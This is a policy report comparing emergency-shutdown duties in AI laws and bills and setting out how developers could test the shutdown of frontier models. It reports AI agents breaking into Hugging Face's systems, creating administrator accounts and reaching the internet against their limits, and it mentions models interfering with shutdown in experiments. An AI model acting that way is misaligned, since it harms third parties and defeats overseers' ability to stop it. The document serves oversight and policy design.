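> **The developer shall test this capability before training begins, every three months after that, and after any change that could affect it [interval]. Each test shall start with a simulated alarm and end in a confirmed stop.**
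>
> **An independent auditor shall watch at least one test a year and report the result, with every fault found, to the Attorney General [witness].**
>
> **If a test fails or is overdue, the developer shall pass a new one within 72 hours or stop training and operating the model until it does [consequence].**

The scope draws on the April text, which included computers that another company provided "by agreement". This scope covers a copy at a cloud company but not open-weight copies, because a person who downloads a public model does not run it for the developer. The time is counted from the first alarm, so the test includes the time taken to decide.

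The first test would have to use a trial run or an older model, since the new one would not exist yet. The later tests would be harder, because a confirmed stop of the whole service every three months would cut off every customer. A legislature might let developers test in overlapping parts, as reactor owners do, and require a complete stop less often. It should then also move the assessment of critical infrastructure ahead of the test, so that customers who cannot do without the service have a fallback ready.

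Having an auditor witness the test would add little cost, because SB 1047 already required an annual audit. It would also bring the clause closer to a duty to demonstrate shutdown, although a developer that passed would not need anyone's approval to continue.

The last addition changes the most, because the developer's own failed test starts the deadline, as it does for the owner of a reactor. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have sought a civil penalty from a developer for breaching the shutdown duty only if the violation caused death, injury, damage to property or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or $10 million for a model that cost $100 million to train. Without such harm or threat, the Attorney General could still have asked a court to order the developer to fix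 a broken shutdown, but would first have had to find out that it was broken.

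## What AI laws and bills since SB 1047 ask developers to prove

By December 2026, two years after the veto, neither the United States nor the European Union had clearly required the developers of the largest AI models to test an emergency shutdown. In a press release from Ted Lieu's office, a supporter of one federal bill complained that "no law guarantees" that these companies can shut down a malfunctioning system. Several lawmakers have tried to change this since AI agents carried out cyberattacks in the summer of 2026. Most of their bills would create a capability duty. Recommendations from California come closest to a demonstration duty, but they are not yet law.

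### The stop button in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, explicitly requires a way to stop "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess borrowers or help to run critical infrastructure. Under Article 14, the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) must design the system so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it with a "'stop' button or a similar procedure" that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

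The Act does not define a safe state, so each provider has to work out what it means for its own system. Software that ranks job applicants can probably just stop, but software that balances an electricity grid needs something to take over from it.

Article 14 on its own requires the capability to stop a high-risk system, but Article 9 comes close to requiring a test of it. The provider must test the system before it goes on the market, against measures and thresholds chosen in advance, to ensure that it meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. These include Article 14, so there is a good argument that the provider has to try the stop at least once. However, the Act sets no interval for repeating the test, and the provider chooses the thresholds.

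The provider must also keep technical documentation for ten years, including signed and dated test reports and an assessment of the human oversight measures. A regulator could therefore ask for the test report on the stop function, and a provider without one would have to explain why. In most cases no outsider has to see the report beforehand, because most providers assess their own systems, as most machine manufacturers do. The Act also requires a new assessment after a substantial modification but, like the machinery rules, has a loophole for changes that the provider planned and assessed in advance.

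A separate article requires the organisation that uses the system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The organisation does not have to hold a drill to test whether those people would decide to press the stop button.

None of this applied yet in December 2026. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law delayed them until December 2, 2027 for most of the uses described above and until August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

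Article 14 also does not cover a general-purpose model on its own. The developers of the most powerful models must separately assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission can request that they restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act does not expressly require these developers to have a stop mechanism, so the Commission could request a withdrawal without knowing whether the developer could carry it out quickly.

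Rules elsewhere go no further on shutdown. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of very large systems to manage risks and respond to safety incidents, but does not itself set a shutdown test. China's 2023 measures on generative AI require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it and correct the model. This duty concerns particular outputs, not the whole system. The United Kingdom has no statute on frontier AI.

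### State laws that leave the shutdown to the developer

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 does not require a shutdown capability or yearly testing, though people often describe it as a shutdown law. That description better fits the bill as introduced, which would have required operators of critical infrastructure controlled by AI to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. They would also have had to review and test a fallback plan every year. The legislature replaced these duties with a milder one. Under the enacted text, the operator "shall develop a risk management policy" that considers recognised standards. A good policy might well include a shutdown and a yearly test.

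The discarded version defined the safe state as human control of the facility, and its yearly test would have checked whether the facility could keep running without the AI. This approach is still worth drafters' attention because an operator that has practised running without the AI has less reason to hesitate before switching it off.

California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, is the main successor to SB 1047. It requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risk and managing safety incidents, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). It omits SB 1047's shutdown duty, probably deliberately, since a committee analysis for legislators (California State Assembly, 2025) noted that the earlier bill would have required developers "to implement shutdown capabilities".

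SB 53 could still make a shutdown test compulsory for a developer that promises one in its framework. According to a later California State Assembly analysis, developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish the framework. The California Legislature attached a civil penalty to breaches. But the developer decides what to promise, as with the safety protocol under SB 1047.

The law's incident reports would not reveal much about a broken shutdown either. Jefferson Public Radio describes the reporting threshold as high. A shutdown that failed during a routine test and hurt nobody would be unlikely to meet it, although a test is the safest time to discover the fault.

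Jefferson Public Radio also reports that New York and Illinois have similar laws. These are the RAISE Act in New York, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, and SB 315 in Illinois. Like SB 53, the RAISE Act relies on published frameworks and incident reports and does not expressly require developers to shut a model down.

Voluntary commitments add little certainty. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards. An auditor working under such an accord could ask to see a shutdown, but the accord is not legally enforceable. It therefore imposes none of the three duties, and a signatory that had never tried its shutdown would not break any law.

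### The AI Kill Switch Act: what must stop

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) is the most detailed federal text on shutdown. Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

The text before the U.S. Congress covers AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at prevailing cloud prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A laboratory that had built a very capable model but not yet sold access to it would therefore have no duties under it, though the model could be as dangerous as any on the market.

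The bill does not impose the shutdown duty directly. It tells the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, to do so by rule within 90 days. The rule must require each covered company to "maintain a technical capability" to:

1. stop inference, which means running the model to produce output
2. end users' access to the system
3. suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk
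4. shut the system down.

The first three items improve on SB 1047, which required only the ability to stop everything. The fourth is vague because the bill does not define "shut down" or explain how it differs from stopping inference. A shutdown might also end training, which the list does not mention.

The bill also doesn't limit the shutdown requirement to copies that the company controls. Read literally, it could require a company to shut down a copy that someone else had downloaded. California's legislature removed the same problem from SB 1047 through several amendments. CISA could soften the requirement by rule, because it must consider how developers make their models' weights available when it updates the definitions each year.

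When CISA writes the shutdown rule, it must consider a graduated set of measures. A company might first slow the system down, disable a capability, or move the operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. Going back to an earlier version needs care because it can make the problem worse, as it did at Knight Capital. CISA must also consider the risk to critical infrastructure, so that question would come up before an emergency, whereas under SB 1047 it would have come up during one.

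### What proof the bill requires, and when

The bill does not require companies to test the capability before an emergency. The word "maintain" arguably means the capability must stay in working order, so a careful company would run tests. CISA could also try to require a test in its rule, which it must reissue every year, but a company might then argue in court that Congress had listed what the rule must require and had left tests out.

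The bill requires CISA to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, which might recommend tests. The standards are due 180 days after the bill becomes law, three months later than the first rule, so companies might have to build their shutdown mechanisms before the standards are published.

Verification becomes compulsory only at the end of an emergency:

1. The Secretary consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and determines that a "covered incident" has occurred.
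2. The Secretary orders the company to take proportionate action.
3. The company preserves the model's weights and operating data, notifies users where practicable and confirms that it has carried out the order.
4. The Secretary verifies this through an audit, operating data, an on-site inspection or another forensic review.

The company has to carry out the order itself. As Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains, the government would not get its own kill switch or direct access to the company's servers. The company may ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration does not suspend the order.

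The audit in the last step could produce excellent evidence because it would examine a real shutdown. But it comes after the danger, and only the company's confirmation of the shutdown triggers it. A company that could not stop its system, and truthfully never confirmed that it had, would not trigger the compulsory audit. The Secretary could still investigate, because the bill allows the Secretary to demand documents and testimony and does not limit this power to emergencies. CISA could therefore ask a company for its shutdown test results at any time, but a company that had never run a test would have none to provide.

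The order may also come too late. A company has 15 days to report a covered incident after learning of it, so the government might not consider an order for two weeks unless it hears of the incident some other way. In an emergency as fast as Knight Capital's, the company has to decide on its own whether to act, and the bill does not say when it should, who should have the authority, or whether anyone should practise. The federal order is more useful against a slow danger or a company that refuses to act.

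Covered incidents include an AI system sabotaging a lawful shutdown instruction, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. They do not include an ordinary fault that stops the shutdown from working, so a company that discovered such a fault would not have to report it.

The definition also excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", which means deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour under controlled conditions. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a test. A court might decide that the agents left the controlled conditions when they reached another company's systems, but OpenAI's lawyers could have argued the opposite. The text is dated July 13, so its drafters probably chose this wording before they knew about the break-in. An exclusion for tests should end as soon as the system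 affects anything outside the test.

### Thirty days to repair a shutdown

A company that violates the Act could pay up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day if the violation concerns an emergency order. Unlike SB 1047, the bill would allow penalties for a missing shutdown capability even without harm or an imminent threat.

However, the bill excuses a "technical defect that results in a violation" if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A company that never tests its shutdown is unlikely to discover a defect, so a hidden failure could last for years without the company owing a penalty.

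The exemption also covers defects found outside tests. Suppose the Secretary orders a company to shut down a dangerous model, and the stop command fails because a login certificate has expired. The engineers fix it 20 days later. The maximum penalty for those 20 days would be $400 million, but the company could point out that, on a literal reading, it has not violated the Act. The Secretary could reply that the company had other ways to obey, such as cutting the power, and that failing to use them was not a technical defect.

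Some exemption of this kind makes sense because, without one, a company that found a fault in its own test would have created evidence against itself, and its lawyers might advise against testing. Congress could keep that benefit while excusing only defects that a company finds in a test and reports, and never a failure to carry out an emergency order. Thirty days is also a long time to run a dangerous system without a working stop, compared with the hours a reactor licence allows.

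Another clause exempts the non-public information that companies submit from disclosure under freedom-of-information laws. This is reasonable for details that would help an attacker, but it could also keep test results from the public unless Congress required CISA to publish pooled figures without company names.

The bill had not become law by December 2026. Bills lapse if they have not passed by the end of a two-year Congress, and the current one ends in early January 2027, so Lieu and Moran would have to reintroduce theirs. They may find more interest in the next Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won both houses in November, and that Moran will be one of three leaders of a new cross-party group on AI safety, which plans to help write bills.

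### Three other bills in Congress

The AI Emergency Button Act, from the Republican senator John Kennedy, is simpler. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) quotes him as saying that any advanced AI model sold in the United States "has got to have a kill switch". The company, not the federal government, would decide when to use it. As Kennedy describes it, the bill would require only that the company be able to shut the model down.

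On September 16, 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to fast-track the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Rand Paul, also a Republican, blocked it, so the Senate never voted on the bill. Paul objected partly to the bill's reach, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions.

Lieu's thresholds partly answer this objection, because a small maker of medical software would fall far below $500 million in revenue. But if that software runs on a large company's model, it stops when the model stops, so a doctor who relies on it may need a fallback.

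LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that six House members, led by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced the bill on July 23, the same day as the AI Kill Switch Act. WLRN reports that the FRONTIER Act would require audits of AI developers and let a new Commerce Department official license independent organisations to assess their practices. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

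The FRONTIER Act would create a power to order a stop without requiring companies to be able to carry one out, so a company could receive an order it is unable to obey. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a shutdown capability, but it could go unexamined. The two bills would fit together well, because the assessors provided for in the FRONTIER Act could examine that capability.

Lau and colleagues write that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act in November and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her new version would override state AI laws only where they were less strict than the bill, so a state that required a shutdown demonstration could keep that requirement.

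The Stop Rogue AI Act is aimed at organisations that have AI agents operating on their networks. Its sponsors, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write guidance on finding and controlling these agents. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Gottheimer's office, lists what the guidance would cover, including how to "allow, deny, or revoke an agent's access" at any time. Federal agencies and their contractors would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and use agents, but the guidance would be voluntary for everyone else.

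The bill would also require organisations to keep a continuous inventory of every agent on their systems and verify who built each one. The inventory would record where the copies are, which the other federal bills do not provide for. For a time, it was unclear whether the bill had been formally introduced. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported its introduction on September 3, and Gottheimer's office announced it on September 9, but a week later WLRN still listed it among bills not yet formally introduced.

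### California's proposal to demonstrate the shutdown

On September 18, 2026, two years after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom ordered two state agencies to recommend, among other things, how California could require a kill switch. The order supports the view that he vetoed the bill because of its scope, not its shutdown requirement.

California's Government Operations Agency prepared the report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* with the state's Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. The report is not binding unless the legislature turns it into law.

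Three descriptions of its shutdown proposal differ in a way that matters for drafting:

- Under Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a press release, companies would develop "verified risk-containment protocols to shut down their models if needed".
- CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists a requirement that large developers "demonstrate the ability to shut down models in emergencies".
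- Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an article in a Dubai newspaper, adds that independent technical bodies would test the procedures periodically.

An assessor could verify a protocol by reading it, which is only a design review. A developer could demonstrate an ability once and never again. Periodic tests by an outsider are stronger than either, and a bill that included them would combine a test duty with a demonstration duty. Legislators who want such tests should specify them in the bill, because the word "verified" would not require them.

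According to Al Bayan, developers would also work with the cloud companies that host their models to prepare procedures for halting training, disabling autonomous agents and restricting access. The tests would check that an advanced model could not resist being shut down or copy parts of itself to other servers. Cutting off the computers would not be a sufficient test, because a copy might already be running elsewhere. None of the older regimes has to test for this, because equipment such as a press brake or a control rod cannot act to prevent a shutdown.

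The assessors would be independent organisations licensed by the state. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, they would turn the state's standards into test procedures, assess developers continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings. This goes further than SB 1047's audits, which did not have to include a shutdown test. A bill based on the new report would still need to replace "periodically" with a specific interval, set a time limit for the shutdown and include a rule on what happens after a failure.

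### How the state's shutdown order would work

California would also gain the power to order a shutdown itself. By Al Bayan's account, the developer would have the first responsibility to contain a problem, and the state would step in only when the danger was grave and the developer could not or would not act. UA.News gives the steps:

1. Officials need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people will lose control of the model.
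2. They choose the least restrictive measure that would remove the threat.
3. The order takes effect immediately. The developer can challenge it and ask a court to suspend it in the meantime.
4. The state withdraws the order when the imminent danger has passed.
5. The Office of Emergency Services investigates, draws lessons and updates its safety guidance.

Officials could act on an imminent threat, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act requires a covered incident to have occurred first. The investigation afterwards resembles the review that American reactor owners must conduct after an unplanned trip (a rapid shutdown).

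Even when required to use the least restrictive measure, the state can choose a narrow one only if the developer has one that works. Anthropic did not have one when the US government ordered it to bar foreign nationals. If California's officials might order a developer to disable one capability or one group of agents, the developer should have to show that it can do each of these, as well as a full shutdown.

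The proposal would also shorten the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 48 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Al Bayan. Faster reporting would make a timely order more likely, though not in an emergency that lasts only minutes.

According to Al Bayan, the report also acknowledges that models already running on servers outside the developer's control are hard to disable. A new bill could address this as SB 1047 did, by limiting the duty to copies the developer controls.

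California's legislators could propose bills from December 7, 2026. Newsom leaves office in January, but his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has said he intends to work with the legislature to turn the recommendations into law.

According to the Legislative Analyst's Office, a proposed California ballot initiative would create a commission to review companies' plans against dangers that include the loss of human control. The commission would issue annual certificates, which it could later modify or revoke, and could also issue emergency orders. If it made a witnessed shutdown a condition of the certificate, companies would have to demonstrate shutdown, much as in the invented example at the start of this report.

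### The texts compared

The table classifies each text by what it requires on shutdown, as of December 2026. "None" means the text creates no express duty to have, test or demonstrate a shutdown.

| Text | Status | Main words or content | Who decides to stop | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Enacted; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | "come to a halt in a safe state" | The people overseeing the system | Capability, with an implied test before sale |
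| Korea's AI Basic Act | In force | Risk management and incident response | The developer | None |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act | In force | "shall develop a risk management policy" | The operator | None |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Publish and follow a safety framework | The developer | None, unless its framework promises one |
| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted; applies from January 2027 | Similar to SB 53 | The developer | None |
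| Illinois's SB 315 | Enacted | Reported as similar to SB 53 | The developer | None reported |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls and outside auditors | The company | None |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill, not passed | "maintain a technical capability" | The company, or the Secretary of Homeland Security by order | Capability; compulsory verification only after an order |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Bill, fast-track blocked | "has got to have a kill switch" (sponsor's summary) | The company | Capability |
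| FRONTIER Act | Bill, being rewritten | Suspension for "imminent catastrophic risk" | The Secretary of Commerce | None reported; an order power and general audits |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Bill, not passed | "allow, deny, or revoke an agent's access" | The organisation using the network | Guidance on capability, with safeguards required in federal purchasing |
| *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* | Recommendation | "demonstrate the ability to shut down models" (CalMatters' summary) | The developer, or the state by order | Demonstration, with periodic independent tests |

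## Testing the shutdown of a frontier AI system, step by step

If California or Congress required AI developers to test an emergency shutdown, the companies would have few earlier tests to copy. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports that 79% of organisations had no tested way to stop an active AI agent in real time, based on a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by Kiteworks, a security software company. Kiteworks benefits from an alarming result, and most of these organisations presumably use AI without training large models themselves. Even so, the result suggests that few have tried such a test. AI developers could take most parts of a test from the older industries, but two events in the summer of 2026 show where they would have trouble.

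### What has to stop

Nobody can confirm that everything has stopped without knowing what was running. The developer therefore needs an inventory of everything it runs, with a shutdown command, a way to confirm the shutdown, and a test for each item.

| What must stop | Command | Confirmation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer access | Refuse all requests for the model | Requests from outside fail in every product and region | Block a test customer, then try each product |
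| Serving processes, the programs that run the model for customers | End them and set the permitted number to zero | The chips go idle and the machines list no such process | Stop one site |
| Internal deployments, such as coding assistants for staff | Withdraw staff access and end the processes | The same checks on internal machines | Ask an employee in another team to use the model |
| Training runs | Save the current state, end the run and block a restart | The chips go idle and no new saved versions appear | Stop a small run halfway through |
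| Agents, with their queued tasks and credentials | End the agents, empty the queues and revoke the credentials | Every old credential fails, and nothing starts at the next scheduled time | Give a harmless agent a task due an hour after the stop |
| Copies at cloud partners | Send the partner an agreed stop order | The partner's process records, and failed requests from outside | Have the partner stop a test copy at night |

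Customer access and serving processes need separate entries because stopping one may not stop the other. If a developer only refuses new requests, an agent already running may continue.

Credentials, such as passwords and access keys, also remain valid after the agent that used them stops. After OpenAI began stopping the agents that had attacked Hugging Face in July, its responders still had to remove 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and end six groups of programs they had started, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Some of the stolen credentials belonged to Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them. A developer can't revoke another company's credentials, so the inventory should include contacts at companies whose systems its agents can reach.

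Anyone with access to a saved copy of the model could start it. The developer should restrict access to these copies but keep them rather than delete them, because investigators will need them. OpenAI moved the saved versions of the model family behind the attack into restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations.

The people who compile the inventory should check the shutdown program's own list against cloud bills, electricity use and records of who has copied the weights, which can reveal a copy missing from the list.

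### How quickly Anthropic withdrew two models

Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June is a rare public example of a developer withdrawing a model from all its customers at once. The government's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time (21:21 UTC) on June 12 and took effect immediately, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

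The outage tracker IsDown (2026) recorded Anthropic's notice of the suspension. Pingoru, a similar service, reproduced the notices of two companies that offered Fable 5 to their own customers (*Amazon Web Services incident*, 2026; *Netlify incident*, 2026).

| Notice | Time on June 13 (UTC) | Time since the order |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has suspended access | 00:50 | 3 hours 29 minutes |
| Amazon Web Services: Anthropic has asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions | 01:26 | 4 hours 5 minutes |
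| Netlify: requests to Fable 5 are failing | 08:25 | 11 hours 4 minutes |

The table shows when the companies posted their notices, and access may have ended earlier. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports only that the shutdown came by Friday night, which fits the first notice. The notices are good evidence that Anthropic could withdraw customer access within hours, but they do not show when the last server stopped running either model.

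In a test, the developer should record the stop directly from the machines. A status page is a poor substitute for that record. For example, Netlify marked its incident as resolved on June 15, although Fable 5 did not return until July 1.

The episode also shows that a tester would have to try many routes to a model. The Next Web (2026) reported that the suspension affected Anthropic's chat service, its programming interface, Claude Code and Cowork. It also affected products other companies had built on the model. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 in every version of its coding assistant, Copilot. A tester who tried only Anthropic's website would have missed a copy that Amazon was still serving.

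The order also covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff, so cutting off customers alone would not have satisfied it. This is why internal deployments have their own row in the inventory.

Some dependent services had a fallback. Notion, which makes software for notes and project planning, switched its customers' custom agents from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model, according to a notice reproduced by Pulsetic (2026), another status tracker. It could do this because the order did not cover Anthropic's other models. If a developer had to stop all its models, a fallback from the same developer would stop too, so an essential service needs a fallback from another source.

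### What no developer can recall

Anyone who has downloaded a model's published weights has a complete copy that works without contact with the developer. The developer can remove its download page, ask other websites to do the same and withdraw the licence for future downloads. These steps slow the spread of new copies but don't stop the existing ones. The same is true of stolen weights and of a copy that an agent has started on a stranger's computer.

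Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI runs on phones, laptops and data centre networks, and that someone would have to find all of it before shutting it down. This is probably too pessimistic for the largest models, which far fewer places can run because they need servers with many specialised chips. The owner of those servers may agree to switch them off, but someone has to find the owner first, and the owner could refuse. The developer therefore can't count a copy on those servers as one it can stop.

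Weights held by a cloud partner are less of a problem, because a contract can require the partner to stop running them and delete them. The developer still relies on the partner's records to confirm the deletion.

A shutdown also cannot undo what an agent has already done. For example, the agent may have sent emails or given instructions that another company's software has already acted on. The developer can only trace such actions and warn the people they affect.

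The inventory should separately list everything the developer can no longer recall, with the release date, the known hosts and the people to warn. Otherwise, a developer that had published its weights could report that it had reached 100% of its inventory while most copies of the model kept running.

### A stop that does not need the model's help

In experiments, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. A shutdown test must therefore not depend on the model's cooperation.

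The stop command should go to the machines that run the model. The developer may give an agent time to close open transactions, as in a category 1 stop, but the machines must stop the agent at a fixed deadline.

No model or agent should hold a credential that can cancel the stop or restart the processes. The tester has to check both the permissions in the design and those that exist on the day of the test. OpenAI had not planned for its agents to have administrator accounts, but its responders found 22 of them.

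Confirmation has to come from outside the model too. Idle chips, falling power use and a lack of network traffic are good evidence that it has stopped. An agent's message saying so is very weak evidence, because sending it suggests the agent is still running.

The developer can test all this by replacing the model with a simple program that ignores every request to stop. A shutdown that works only when the program complies fails the test. The program is cheap and harmless, but it does not imitate a model that actively works against the shutdown, so the check on permissions is still necessary.

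A forced stop that bypasses the model works even when the model has crashed or an intruder is controlling it. It loses unfinished work, but in an emergency that matters much less than stopping the system. For routine maintenance, a developer could reasonably argue for instructing the model to stop first to avoid that loss, since its models nearly always comply.

### Four measurements

The result of a test needs four numbers, and the rule that requires the test should define each of them:

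- **Time from alarm to decision** runs from the first recorded warning to the order to stop. Warnings should include reports from staff and outsiders as well as automatic alerts.
- **Time from decision to the last process stopped** ends only when the slowest entry in the inventory has stopped. If one never stops, the test has no finishing time and the developer must say so.
- **Share of the inventory reached** is the number of entries confirmed as stopped within the time limit, divided by the number in the independently compiled inventory. An entry without confirmation counts as still running.
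- **False restarts** are processes that start again without a deliberate reset and a separate start command. The tester should watch for them for at least a day, because some scheduled tasks run only once a day.

The developer should report the four numbers separately, because in a combined score a quick decision would offset a copy that was still running.

### Why 39 sites out of 40 is a failure

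Suppose a developer runs a model at 40 sites and must stop it everywhere within fifteen minutes of the first alarm. In a test, the alarm sounds at 2:00 a.m. and the manager on duty orders the stop at 2:06. By 2:08, 38 sites have stopped. Another stops at 2:17, eleven minutes after the order, and the last site keeps running.

The developer could report that it stopped 97.5% of its sites in an average of 2.2 minutes. Both figures are arithmetically correct, but they obscure the developer's failure to stop the other 2.5%.

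The 97.5% includes the slow site, which missed the 2:15 deadline. The share reached within the fifteen-minute limit was 95%. Counting from the decision would have hidden the miss, because the slow site took only eleven minutes from that point.

The average leaves out the site that never stopped, since it has no stopping time. If the testers instead entered the time at which they gave up, the average would depend on how long they waited and would not measure the shutdown. It would be 3.7 minutes if they waited an hour and 38 minutes if they waited a day.

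It also gives the last site too little weight. After the decision, the first 39 sites ran for a combined 87 minutes. The fortieth is still running after 87 minutes, so it alone runs for longer than the other 39 combined.

A reactor can shut down safely with one control rod stuck outside the core, because all the rods act on the same chain reaction. Copies of an AI model run separately, so stopping 39 of them does not stop the fortieth. The fortieth may even receive more requests, since many online services automatically redirect requests from failed sites to working ones. If the danger is an agent with stolen credentials, one working site may be enough for it to cause harm.

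The developer should therefore pass only if the shutdown works for every entry in the inventory. A lawmaker could allow exceptions that the developer declares before the test, such as a site without power because of building work. Allowing any 5% of sites to fail would let the developer choose the exceptions afterwards.

The cause of each failure also matters. If the slow site lost the first command and waited nine minutes for the next attempt, engineers can fix that by shortening the wait. But suppose the last site opened a month ago, nobody added it to the shutdown program's list, and the testers noticed it only because it appeared on an electricity bill. The program would have sent 39 commands, received 39 confirmations and reported complete success with the fortieth site missing from its list.

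Even a perfect result would count as one test, not forty, since every site received the same command from the same program.

### How long OpenAI took to find and stop its agents

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack gives real times for detection and stopping. The dates come from OpenAI's technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). Hours are in UTC.

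1. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet when it should not have.
2. On July 5, after an internal service failed, staff opened a security incident. They rebuilt the service and resumed the evaluations.
3. Between July 11 and 13, the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
4. On July 16, Hugging Face announced the intrusion. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.
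5. On July 19 at 12:03, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual account activity.
6. At 17:37 that day, responders began to stop the evaluation runs.
7. On July 20, OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the attack. It said so publicly on July 21.
8. By July 23, staff had reported that all work involving the model family was shut down.
9. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model behind the attack and of models derived from it.
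10. On July 29, it found and shut down another saved version from the same family, which had been getting little traffic.

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the intrusion to recognise that its own agents were responsible. The attack on Hugging Face had ended six days before the alert on July 19. Even a stop command that worked perfectly would not have helped during the attack, because nobody yet knew to use it.

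The time from alarm to decision depends heavily on which warning counts as the alarm. OpenAI began to stop the runs 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert on July 19, but about seven weeks after the warning in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or did not act on several signs. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board, although another team had seen it in use. A rule that counted only automatic alerts would leave out this failure.

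Since the attack, OpenAI has required staff to pause the activity that triggers one of its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This change is sensible because staff no longer have to prove that the danger is real before they act. If the rule had been in place on July 19, staff would have begun stopping the runs about five hours earlier, though it is not clear that an alert about unusual account activity would have counted as severe.

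OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved the monitors it used in its investigation after learning what had happened. A fairer test would use an emergency that the people who built the monitors had not seen.

The last three dates show how hard it is to confirm a stop. After the July 23 report that everything in the family was shut down, OpenAI stopped more work on July 25 and found another version on July 29. The report may have used a narrower definition of what had to stop, or staff may have missed something. The last known stop came ten days after the alert. OpenAI is now building tools that can halt evaluations across the company by type of work, agent or task. These should make a stop much faster, but they would need a complete inventory to reach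 a forgotten copy.

### From the inventory to an unannounced drill

A developer can build up to a realistic test in six steps, starting with those that can do the least harm.

| Step | What it reveals | Main cost | How dependent services are protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Copies and credentials that the shutdown would miss | Staff time, again after every change | Nothing stops; staff record who depends on each entry |
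| Tabletop exercise | Unclear authority and missing contacts | Half a day for senior staff | Nothing stops; critical customers can take part |
| Component tests | A broken alarm, command or confirmation | Little, once automated | The tests use separate accounts and servers |
| Staged stop of one site or service | Faults and false restarts in the live system | Some lost capacity | Other sites take over the work first |
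| End-to-end stop on a replica | Faults between the links, and the total time | Chips and engineers for the replica | The replica has no customers |
| Unannounced drill | Whether the staff on duty notice and decide | Interrupted work, and some risk of a mistaken live stop | The command goes to the replica, and a real alarm ends the drill |

**Inventory.** The developer should update the list whenever it opens a site, signs up a cloud partner or gives agents access to a new system. It should also ask customers which of their services people depend on. ITPro reports that Darren Guccione, who runs the security company Keeper Security, advises those customers to keep their own inventory of which critical processes use an AI model, who provides the model, and which data and systems are connected to it. A developer with this information can warn the right people before a staged stop.

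In a **tabletop exercise**, the people who would handle an emergency talk through an invented one. A good scenario, based on the events of July, is that another company announces an attack on its systems, but none of the developer's own alarms has gone off. The exercise can show whether anyone asks if the developer's agents did it, and whether participants know who may stop the agents if the head of security is on a plane. A hospital's representative could then explain what would happen to patients if the model became unavailable for an hour. The exercise is cheap and often finds obvious gaps, but people may describe a braver decision than they would make in a real emergency.

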